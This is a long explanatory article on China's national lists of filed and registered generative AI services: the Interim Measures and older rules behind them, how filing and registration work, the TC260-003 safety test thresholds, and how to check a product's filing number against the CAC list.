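# China's January 2025 list of filed generative AI services

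## What the January 2025 notice says and which rules it rests on

On 8 January 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, announced that 302 generative AI services had completed a national procedure called filing (备案) by the end of 2024. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The CAC also counted 105 applications that run on a model somebody else has already filed. These had completed a lighter procedure, called registration (登记), with the CAC's provincial branches. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China generally needs to complete one of these procedures, so the two lists are the closest thing to an official record of the generative AI products on the Chinese consumer market.

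The notice belongs to a series that the CAC publishes under the title 关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告, roughly "Announcement on the release of information on filed generative AI services". The law firm newsletter Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) dates this notice to 8 January, and the regulatory news service MLex reported it the next day in *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). In the short text, the CAC first gives the counts, citing the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, as its authority. It then tells providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" that they can file or register through their local office. The latest notice in the series, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), has the same two parts, and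 its second paragraph includes a duty to display a service's filing or registration number. That notice links to a separate running list of the filed services.

The figure of 302 is a running total, made up of 64 services from 2023 and the 238 that the notice gives for 2024. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites cumulative counts from the CAC's annual report of 64 services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024. Nearly half of the 2024 additions (114) therefore came after the August count. The 105 applications should not be added to the total, because each uses a model that has its own entry among the filed services.

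English reports blur the difference between filing and registration. CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025) says the 302 services had "completed registration", and Cui describes services as "registered with the CAC", but both are referring to filing.

### Who the Interim Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central bodies, including the ministries of education, science and industry, issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Two of the 24 articles in the Chinese text (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) largely determine who has to appear on a list.

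Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content-generating services "to the public" in mainland China (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, in AGORA's archived English translation). They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank that runs a model for its own staff is exempt, as is a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, note that the April 2023 draft lacked this exemption. In their view, it greatly lightened the burden on developers and eased the worries of firms that wanted AI for internal work.

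It is not entirely clear what counts as serving "the public". Article 22 defines providers to include any organisation that offers generative AI through an API, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Yet Daily Sabah's *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available*, a news report from August 2023, says that products for business customers needed no prior approval. These accounts are consistent if the business customer uses the tool only internally. If it offers the model to its own consumers, some organisation in the chain is serving the public, but the Measures do not specify which.

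Article 17 requires a provider whose service meets the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and to file its algorithm under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. Article 6 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* required both steps for every generative product offered to the public, and the provider had to submit the assessment to the CAC before launch.

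Article 17 mentions only the filing of *algorithms*. It names neither of the procedures counted in the January notice, and the word for registration, 登记, appears nowhere in the Measures. Two weeks after the Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, also for Han Kun, listed the core requirements as algorithm filing and the security assessment, and said that they were working from limited practical experience. The CAC built the filing of whole services on Article 17, and registration came as a further, lighter tier. The Measures therefore provide a legal basis for the two lists but very little of the procedure behind them.

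### The public-opinion test

Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". That phrase comes from CAC regulations issued in November 2018, years before public chatbots, and translated into English by Creemers (2018) in *Translation*. China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media, described the regulations' purpose as putting safeguards on any online service that might shape the news agenda or support collective action.

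The definition covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and similar services or functions. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinion or that can move the public "to engage in specific activities".

A chatbot that talks to one user at a time doesn't fit the definition neatly, because it is not a forum and its answers reach other people only if the user passes them on. But the definition could still cover it. "Information sharing" is a broad term, a chatbot inside a messaging app may well be a mini-app, and the second part of the definition has no obvious limit. The definition also has no threshold for the number of users and no exception for small firms or harmless subjects. The 2018 regulations also let city-level offices and the police call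 for an assessment by written notice.

王 and 杨, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide from the law firm Guantao, report that the authorities read the public-opinion test broadly, and suggest that any service providing information to the public may meet it. On that reading, much of the relief that the final Measures gave over the draft disappears, because few consumer products can count on falling outside the test. A provider could argue that its recipe generator could never sway public opinion, but it would be risky to rely on that argument without first asking the local office.

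### The older rules behind Article 17

The 2022 regulation that Article 17 refers to was written mainly for feeds, rankings and dispatch systems. It can cover generative AI because its Article 2 includes "generative or synthetic-type" algorithms, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*. Under Article 24, a provider that meets the public-opinion test must report details including its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days after starting the service. If the documents are complete, the authorities must grant the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. Article 27 adds the security assessment requirement and leaves the details to other state rules.

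Those other rules include the 2018 regulations, which are stricter on timing and require a provider to hand in its security report before a new service goes online. The authorities then review the report on paper, can order the provider to repeat a poor assessment, and can inspect the premises.

Together, these texts describe a report before launch and a filing shortly after it. Neither contains a general rule that the provider must wait for permission, but in practice it must. Daily Sabah described a system in which companies need clearance before they release a mass-market AI product, and the English-language press has called the result "approval" ever since. The Interim Measures deal with administrative permits separately, in Article 23, which suggests that filing was not meant to be a licence.

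刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds a similar problem with algorithm filing: its legal character is disputed, the required content is poorly defined, and the arrangements for public disclosure are lacking. 刘 would treat filing as an "administrative fact", a category for official acts that do not themselves grant or remove rights. That category would not easily fit the filing of generative AI services, because a company cannot open its product to the public without an entry.

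A third set of rules, on "deep synthesis", came between the 2022 regulation and the Interim Measures and has been in force since 10 January 2023. Besides deepfakes, the definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) covers question-and-answer dialogue, music generation and image generation, which make up most of what people now call generative AI. Article 19 repeats the duty to file and extends it to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind another provider's service. Article 20 calls for a security assessment when a provider launches a new product or function that meets the public-opinion test.

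Article 13 requires app stores to check a service's assessment and filing, and to reject or remove services that break the rules. This had consequences even before the Interim Measures took effect. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT and told the developers that they lacked the licences that deep synthesis services need in China.

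### Three procedures, one company

Algorithm filings go into the algorithm registry, a CAC database that dates from 2022 and is much larger than the two lists in the January notice. People easily confuse the registry with these lists. In June 2023 the CAC published a batch of deep synthesis algorithms from companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance as part of the registry, but TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) presented it as a new register of AI services with 41 companies. None of the chatbots concerned had yet completed filing under the Interim Measures, which were not finalized until the following month.

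Suppose that Lanhe, an invented firm in Guangzhou, trains its own language model and opens a chatbot to the public. Lanhe needs a *filing*, so it applies to the local office for Guangdong province, which tests the service and passes the case up to the CAC. The completed filing is then added to the list, which had 302 entries in January 2025.

Next, Lanhe releases a travel planner. The planner has no model of its own and sends each question through an API to a model that another company has already filed. Lanhe therefore needs *registration* with the local office, and the planner belongs with the 105. Registration is simpler than filing because applicants do not have to submit a security assessment report, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide comparing the three procedures.

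Lanhe also runs a short-video feed that picks clips for each viewer. The feed generates nothing, so it belongs on neither list, but its ranking algorithm belongs in the *algorithm registry*, which Lanhe enters through a national online system. The algorithm that writes the chatbot's answers belongs there too, because Article 17 explicitly requires algorithm filing. The chatbot therefore gets two numbers from two procedures. If a Lanhe salesman says that the firm's algorithm "has been filed with the CAC", that may be true, but it does not show whether the chatbot has completed the filing that the January notice counts.

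And if Lanhe's accountants use the model to summarise invoices, with no outside users, that use falls outside the Interim Measures altogether.

### From the first approvals to a public list

The first services cleared the new system about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) reported the approvals, citing people familiar with the matter. On 31 August 2023, Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan each announced that their chatbots were open to everyone. Until then, the four had labelled them "invite-only" or "beta testing", according to Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*. Baidu's Ernie Bot topped Apple's chart of free apps in China the same day.

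The batch comprised 11 models, according to Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, named eight of the developers: the four above, ByteDance, the start-up MiniMax, and two research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Chinese media also listed Tencent among the 11, but the company did not respond to reporters' questions.

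At first, the public learned from company statements and unnamed sources who had cleared the procedure. Alibaba, whose own model had not yet launched, told Reuters that it expected the regulators to release a list within a week. The CAC published its national list seven months later, on 2 April 2024. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) reported that the list gave each model's name, the entity that had filed it, its territory and its number. The CAC has added to the same page since, and its notice of November 2026 still links there.

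## How a service is filed or registered

Companies learn the procedure from local offices, technical standards and practitioners' handbooks rather than from the Interim Measures. In *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, 崔, 范, 魏 and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail and warn that local offices differ somewhat in the documents they want. In 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The resulting article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

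### Choosing the route

The choice between filing and registration is hardest when a company has changed a borrowed model. According to 崔 and colleagues, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on extra data) must file its product, even if the original model is on the list. If Lanhe, the invented Guangzhou firm, fine-tuned the model behind its travel planner on its own hotel reviews, it would need to file the planner instead of registering it.

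崔 and colleagues consider a beta test that anyone can join to be a service to the public, because the rules have no exemption for one. They list assuming otherwise among companies' common mistakes. 解 and 赵 gave similar advice in 2023 and thought the risk grew with the number of testers.

### The algorithm registry entry

The company typically begins with the algorithm registry. Officials must accept the company's details before it can enter an algorithm and link that algorithm to a product. The company uploads a signed commitment, a description of who is responsible for algorithm security, a self-assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication.

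In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used the registry's user manual to work out what officials receive. Companies use the form to give the name and source of each training dataset and to state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. The public usually sees a single page, which is too general to reveal much about the algorithm.

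The legal limit is 30 working days, but 解 and 赵 say this filing usually takes two to three months because officials often ask for corrections. The sources Bit Wise consulted still regarded it as largely a formality compared with filing a generative AI service. They disagreed about whether the company starts the filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask for it. 崔 and colleagues say either can happen.

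### Preparing the documents

The company next asks its local office for the application form, and may have to take a test to get it. In Beijing, the company submits an information sheet, waits its turn and brings the model in for an on-site evaluation before it receives the form. Guangdong also runs a preliminary test, to which 崔 and colleagues suggest sending two or three people from the product, compliance and algorithm teams.

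On the form, the company describes what the service does, who it is for, where the training data came from and whether the model builds on one that is already filed. It attaches five documents:

- The security self-assessment gives the results of the company's tests of its training data, the model's answers and its refusals. It also describes safeguards, such as the handling of complaints.
- The service agreement covers the rights and duties of the provider and the user, including privacy.
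- The data annotation rules are the instructions for the people who label training data. There are separate rules for labels that teach the model a task and labels that make its answers safer.
- The blocked keyword list contains the terms that the service uses to catch forbidden requests and answers.
- The test question set contains the questions behind the results in the self-assessment.

崔 and colleagues allow about five months for work before submission: one to prepare data, two to train the model and two to adjust it. A company with a finished model would presumably need less time.

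### Submission, testing and the number

The company usually gives the local office bound paper copies stamped with its official seal, along with matching electronic files and test accounts. Guangdong asks for 20 accounts, ten with the safety filters on and ten with them off. The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model produces before a keyword filter removes anything.

The officials check the documents and question the model. No official source describes their questions, but all the insiders who talked to Bit Wise expected content control to come first. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company receives comments, retunes the model and submits it again, sometimes more than once.

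The local office then sends the case to the CAC. According to 崔 and colleagues, the CAC brings in experts, consults other authorities, including those for industry and the police, and tests the model again. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to the public list. In 2024, the sources for Bit Wise's article disagreed about whether local offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the papers, and practice may have varied by province.

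A company can change its model after filing. The technical standards require the company to have a system for repeating its own assessment after an important update, but the public record rarely shows such changes. In *China's AI Landscape*, a ChinaTalk analysis of the filing records, Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models come under a single "DeepSeek" entry. In its notice for September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported 133 new filings and a change to the details of only one existing service.

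### The shorter route for applications

An application that calls a filed model unchanged goes through fewer steps. The company gets a registration form from the local office and shows which filed service it uses. It also submits a service agreement, a keyword list, test questions, test accounts and its internal safety rules, which must include a chapter on blocking illegal content. It does not have to submit data annotation rules or a security self-assessment.

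The local office still reviews the papers and tests the product, and it can send the application back for changes. According to 崔 and colleagues, the office also reports successful cases to the CAC before the company gets its launch number. The CAC's own notices describe registration simply as the work of local offices, so reporting to the CAC may be little more than record-keeping.

### The numerical tests of 2024

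The self-assessment has had detailed numerical targets since 29 February 2024, when China's national cybersecurity standards committee released the technical document TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the many organisations that helped draft it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a full English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

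TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

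A sample passes if it contains none of these risks. The main requirements are as follows:

| Item | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk | – |
| Question bank for testing answers | 2,000, with 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | – |
| Bank of questions to refuse | 500, with 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | – |
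| Bank of questions to answer | 500, with 20 for each listed topic | – |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% pass |
| Model answers, checked by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% pass each time |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
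| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The classifier in the table is a model that sorts content by type of risk. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of the source's material is illegal or "unhealthy".

The bank of questions that the model should answer covers topics including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company cannot pass with a model that avoids every sensitive subject, because the model has to discuss these topics acceptably.

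The overall sizes of the keyword list and the 2,000-question bank are recommendations and do not affect the assessment's conclusion. Local offices can be stricter. Guangdong's asks for at least 200 keywords for each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks, twice the national figure for discrimination.

The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. A report can conclude that the company only partly meets the requirements if it explains the gaps. TC260-003 doesn't specify what officials should do with such a report.

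### How many failures are allowed

Suppose Lanhe draws 1,000 questions from its bank and staff check the model's answers by hand. The model needs a pass rate of at least 90%, so it fails if more than 100 answers contain any of the 31 risks. The keyword and classifier checks have the same limit.

At least 96% of the 4,000 training items checked by hand must pass, so up to 160 may be bad. If Lanhe has 10 million items, its software must check at least 1 million, and up to 20,000 of that million may be bad. In the refusal tests, the model may answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 it should answer.

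Luck plays some part near the limit. A model that fails 11% of the questions in a very large bank would still pass about one in six random draws of 1,000 questions. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Lanhe writes its own bank, and TC260-003 sets the number and coverage of the questions but not their difficulty. A good score in the self-assessment is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do when officials ask their own questions.

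### What the national standard changed

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The standard keeps nearly all the figures above but moves most of them to an appendix "for reference". The 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources remain in the main text. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which is not legally enforceable, but regulators and companies widely use such standards to judge compliance, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

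The appendix requires some companies to do more testing. Companies must now sample training data separately for text, images, audio and video, so one that trains on text and images checks 4,000 items of each by hand. The question banks must cover every content type and language the service offers. But the separate keyword and classifier checks of the answers become one technical check. The standard also requires regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

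The new text omits two earlier requirements. One was to check the supply chain for chips and software, and the other was for companies building on someone else's foundation model to use a filed one. Dropping the second may have changed little in practice. 崔 and colleagues, writing after the standard took effect, still treat a service built on an unfiled foreign open-source model as a filing failure and advise companies to choose a filed model.

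### Notification or licence?

Specialists have disagreed about whether a company is merely informing the state or asking for its permission. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang emphasizes how light the requirements are, reporting lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only have to lodge their security assessments with local offices, without getting a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that regulators turned the process into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

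The 2024 interviews mostly support Sheehan on filing. Officials could test a product before launch, ask for repeated retuning and keep it offline in the meantime. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really "fail", since it can always adjust the model and try again. But it could be stuck in that cycle for a long time, even though the process sounds gentler than a licence.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the system can calculate a rejection rate. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily been rejected. Academic institutions, for instance, had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

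The interviews covered only a few lawyers over three months, and their accounts sometimes conflicted, but later evidence is consistent with the interviews. 崔 and colleagues describe tests at both the local office and the CAC, either of which can send the company back to make changes. Qian says the wait is usually two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for an application that uses an existing one, though it varies widely.

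Filing resembles licensing because officials can withhold the filing number until the model's answers change. Long waits alone don't prove that this is licensing, because an overloaded office would also be slow. One of the lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full review only for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs.

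Zhang's description fits registration better than filing, because the local office handles most of the work and the company writes no assessment report. But officials still test the product first and can return it for changes. So filing works as a licence in practice, whatever its legal form, and registration is a lighter check, but more than notification.

### New categories in 2026

The basic procedure was still in place in late 2026, but the CAC had begun to report two kinds of service separately within its totals. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one that offers human-like interaction.

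On-device services use a model stored on the phone. The CAC announced the first seven on 15 July 2026. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, while MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names ZTE, the company behind Nubia. According to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the CAC counted these seven among the 124 services that completed filing in July and August. Three more in September and October brought the number of on-device services to ten.

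A model installed on a phone can run without a connection, so the provider can't rely on a filter on its own servers. GB/T 45654 has a section for this case. Users must activate the service through an official channel, and the phone itself must screen the model's output, for example with a keyword list, and keep safety logs. When the phone goes online, it receives new keywords and security updates. The provider must also be able to repair flaws in the model, and must repeatedly remind users to update if they have gone a long time without a major update.

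The CAC and four other central bodies issued a separate regulation for the human-like category on 10 April 2026. It took effect on 15 July, the day of the first on-device announcement. The regulation covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). This clearly includes AI companions, but probably not ordinary customer-service bots. Providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors, according to Legal 500's summary. These duties are in addition to the usual procedure, since the CAC's November notice includes its one human-like service in the ordinary count of completed filings.

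## How to check a product against the lists

Anyone can check a Chinese AI product by searching the CAC's running list for the number the product displays, but both a match and a missing entry are easy to misread.

### Reading an entry

Each row on the list of filed services describes one model. The records include the model's name, the filing entity, the place, the filing number and an approval date. The approval date appears in the spreadsheet behind *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of CAC records up to April 2025 by the research firm Trivium China.

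The filing entity is a registered company, often not the one whose brand is on the product. The location given is normally the province of the local office that handled the filing.

A registered application has a launch number instead of a filing number, and its entry is for a product rather than a model. The Guangzhou guide gives the same CAC page for both kinds of number. Local offices also publish notices, and Shanghai's notice covers both filings and registrations. If a launch number is missing from the national page, the next place to look is the website of the local office where the company is based.

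### Decoding a filing number

A filing number consists of a place, a name and a date, usually in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese. Later numbers end with a four-digit serial. All but the last of these examples come from Trivium China's data:

| Filing number | Prefix | Name | Date | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-MathGPT-20231016 | Beijing | MathGPT | 16 October 2023 | – |
| Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124 | Guangdong | PengCheng Mind | 24 January 2024 | – |
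| ZhongYangQiYe-QianRang-202406200001 | Central enterprise | Qianrang | 20 June 2024 | 0001 |
| Ningxia-XiYanDaMoXing-202407230001 | Ningxia | Xiyan large model | 23 July 2024 | 0001 |
| ZhongYangQiYe-KunLun-202408090002 | Central enterprise | Kunlun | 9 August 2024 | 0002 |
| ZhongYangQiYe-GuangMing-202410220006 | Central enterprise | Guangming | 22 October 2024 | 0006 |
| Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Shanghai | Apple Intelligence | 16 June 2025 | 0057 |

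"ZhongYangQiYe" means "central enterprise", a company controlled by the central government, and it appears in place of the province. Kunlun, for example, belongs to the oil company PetroChina, so someone who looked for it under PetroChina's home province would miss it.

The serial looks like a running count for each prefix. The three central-enterprise serials rise with their dates, and Ningxia has its own 0001, so there can't be a single national sequence. A count that restarts every day would also fit most of these numbers, but Shanghai would then have had at least 57 cases on one day in June 2025.

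The date in the number is not necessarily the date of approval. Apple's number contains 16 June 2025, but Apple completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to the technology news report *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (快科技, 2026). The earlier date may mark the application or another step in the review. The approval date in the records is the safer guide to when a filing was completed.

Other official numbers can look similar to a filing number. An algorithm registry number has 21 digits and no name in it. PengCheng Mind, a model from a state-backed laboratory in Guangdong, has both the filing number in the table and the registry number 440305532159901240017. Chinese websites also carry a general website number at the foot of the page, such as 京ICP备14042428号 on the CAC's site. This number contains 备, the first character of the word for filing, but has nothing to do with AI.

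### The number on the product

In its November 2026 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires applications and functions that are already live to identify the filed or registered service they use, giving the model's name and the filing or launch number. The company can put this in a prominent position or on the product's details page. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) had already reported the same requirement in April 2025.

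Local guidance varies. Beijing's local office repeats the duty and adds that providers must label AI-generated content, as 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports. 崔 and colleagues say that a provider must also link to the public entry. The Guangzhou bureau says only that companies "may" display a filing or launch number, although it uses "should" for algorithm registry numbers.

The CAC's notice cites no article for the requirement to display a filing number and mentions no penalty for ignoring it. A missing number is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the service is unfiled.

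### A worked check

Suppose that somebody in Shanghai finds the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 on the details page for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices. The check has four steps:

1. Search the CAC's list for the digits 202506160057. The letters are less reliable, because capitalisation varies from one entry to another ("Guangdong", but "ZheJiang").
2. Compare the name. "ZhiNeng" is the pinyin for 智能, "intelligence", and the Chinese name of the service is Apple智能. A search for "Apple Intelligence" could find nothing.
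3. Compare the company. The filing entity is 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司, Apple's technology development company in Shanghai, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), a news report. That fits the Shanghai prefix.
4. Check what the filing covers. In July 2026 it covered only phones. Somebody checking a MacBook that August would have found the right company and the right service, but the filing did not yet extend to laptops.

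The third step matters most for small apps. Under the CAC's wording, an app that runs on DeepSeek could arguably meet the duty to display a filing number by showing DeepSeek's. The number would be genuine and match a row on the list, but that row would be DeepSeek's. If the listed company is not the app's developer, the user should also look for a launch number, or for a separate filing if the developer has fine-tuned the model.

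Some organisations ask for the same details before they rely on a model. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, asks any team that fine-tunes an existing model whether that model is filed. If it is, the team enters the filing entity, date and number.

Third-party spreadsheets are easier to search than the official notices, but any result from them should be confirmed on the CAC's page. Trivium China's spreadsheet has separate tabs for generative AI services and for algorithms from the registry, so a match in the algorithm tab doesn't show that a product is on the generative AI list. Trivium China also warns of small errors and duplicates, and Qian warns that the data sets behind *China's AI Landscape* may have gaps.

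### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a named company completed the procedure for a named service, but not which version of the model is running. Entries cover model families, and Qian points out that the many 2025 releases from three leading developers appear simply as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. A user therefore can't tell from the DeepSeek entry whether officials ever tested the version now in use.

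A single filing number also may not cover every model inside a product. Apple Intelligence in China can use Alibaba's Qwen model through Siri, the writing tools and visual search. Apple also trained its own model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report that 凤凰网 cites. Apple's filing number doesn't identify which of these models produced a given answer.

A company might also be dishonest about its filing. 崔 and colleagues call it a "false filing" (假备案) when a company obtains its entry with false documents, or later makes a major change without updating the filing. In either case, the row would look normal. Companies also put the numbers on their products themselves, so a dishonest one could copy another company's number. Comparing the names would expose a crude copy, but not a product that claims to use a filed model while running a different one.

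### How changes appear

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to report changes to a filing and to cancel it when necessary. The CAC rarely publishes such changes, and its notice for September and October 2026 lists only one. Developers surely updated far more than one model in those two months, so most updates evidently don't lead to a published change.

The CAC did not name the service, but Apple Intelligence is an obvious candidate. On 9 November, Shanghai's local office announced that Apple Intelligence had added Apple tablets and laptops and had completed filing for them. The announcement's text in 北京日报's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026) does not mention the CAC's count.

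The extension could be the one change in the CAC's notice, but the dates don't establish this. The CAC's count ends on 31 October, nine days before the Shanghai announcement. Announcements can trail decisions, though. Apple completed its first filing on 8 July, and the CAC announced it on 15 July. The extension could be the change in the notice if officials approved it in late October, but if they approved it in November, it belongs to the next period and the notice refers to a different filing.

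Apple's addition of two types of device led to a public announcement, but DeepSeek's move from V3 to R1 did not change the list. One likely reason is that on-device filings are tied to the hardware. The July filing named phones as the devices that would run the service, so it plainly did not cover laptops. An ordinary chatbot's entry has no comparable limit that would exclude a new version.

### When a product is missing

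A product can lawfully be missing from the list for several reasons. It may be exempt under Article 2 of the Interim Measures because it is not open to the public in mainland China. It may also be a registered application, with a launch number in a local notice.

A service may be listed under another name. Large groups file through their subsidiaries, so the entry for Alibaba's logistics model is ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116, after the subsidiary Cainiao. Trivium China found 2,353 company names across the generative AI services and the algorithm registry, and estimated that they represented about 2,000 separate companies. Foreign brands can be even harder to trace. Grammarly, the writing assistant, appears to be listed, possibly through a local consulting firm. It helps to search for the operating company named in the product's terms of service as well as the brand.

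The application may still be under review. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so an outsider can't tell whether an unlisted company is waiting for a decision, has had its application sent back, or never applied. The wait can be long. If the date in Apple's number marks an early stage of its application, the company had an application pending for more than a year without appearing on the list.

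Publication adds further delay. The CAC's latest notice covers September and October and came out on 20 November. A service that completed filing on 1 September could have waited 80 days for that notice, unless the CAC announced it separately, as it did with the first phone services. Local notices can be quicker. Beijing's local office announced six newly filed services on 28 October, more than three weeks before the national notice.

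None of these explanations makes it lawful to launch first and file later. 崔 and colleagues describe companies that skip the procedure altogether and others that miss it by mistake, for example because they believe an entry in the algorithm registry is enough. The authorities treat both kinds of company alike.

### What happens to unfiled services

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the authorities first apply the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws have no applicable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The provider may also face police or criminal penalties if its conduct breaks other laws.

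崔 and colleagues collected three examples from 2025, which differ a good deal in severity:

- In Jiangsu, the local office found 50 websites and 42 apps that generated text, images or audio without filing or registration. It told them to complete the procedure by a deadline.
- In Zhejiang, a technology company ran an app that swapped faces in photos and videos and made still photos dance. It had not carried out the required security assessment, and the app was taken off the stores. The CAC publicised the case in September 2025.
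- In Shanghai, the local office had ordered three websites to take down their generative AI functions. On a follow-up inspection, it found that they had restored the functions without passing a security assessment. It opened penalty cases against all three, its first under the Interim Measures.

The Zhejiang case is weaker evidence about filing than the other two. 崔 and colleagues classify it as an unfiled service, but the CAC describes it as a deep synthesis app without a security assessment. The breach might have led to the same result under the older rules.

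The authorities in Jiangsu and Shanghai first ordered corrections, and the penalty cases came only after the Shanghai websites defied such an order. According to the Jiangsu figures, dozens of services in that province were online without an entry on either list until inspectors looked for them. The fact that a product still works is therefore poor evidence that it has been filed.

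## What the lists show about China's AI industry

More than four in five of the services filed by late 2024 came from Beijing, Shanghai and three coastal provinces. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a report for the state-run China Internet Network Information Center, breaks down the CAC's list by place as of that November. Of 309 entries, Beijing had 96, Shanghai 84, Guangdong 36, Zhejiang 25 and Jiangsu 18. Sichuan came next with nine, and ten provinces and regions had one each. Another six came from companies under the central government and so were not counted under any province.

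The November total of 309 is slightly too high, because the CAC counted only 302 filed services at the end of December. The error may be in the Shanghai count. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reported 60 filed models for the city by the end of 2024, 24 fewer than in the November tally. Wang and colleagues may have included some registered applications. Without those 24 entries, the November total would be 285, which is consistent with 302 a month later. Shanghai's share would be about 20% instead of 27%, still second to Beijing's.

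The November tally doesn't cover owners or fields, but individual entries from the period show how much the services differ. Trivium China describes several of them:

- PengCheng Mind is a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
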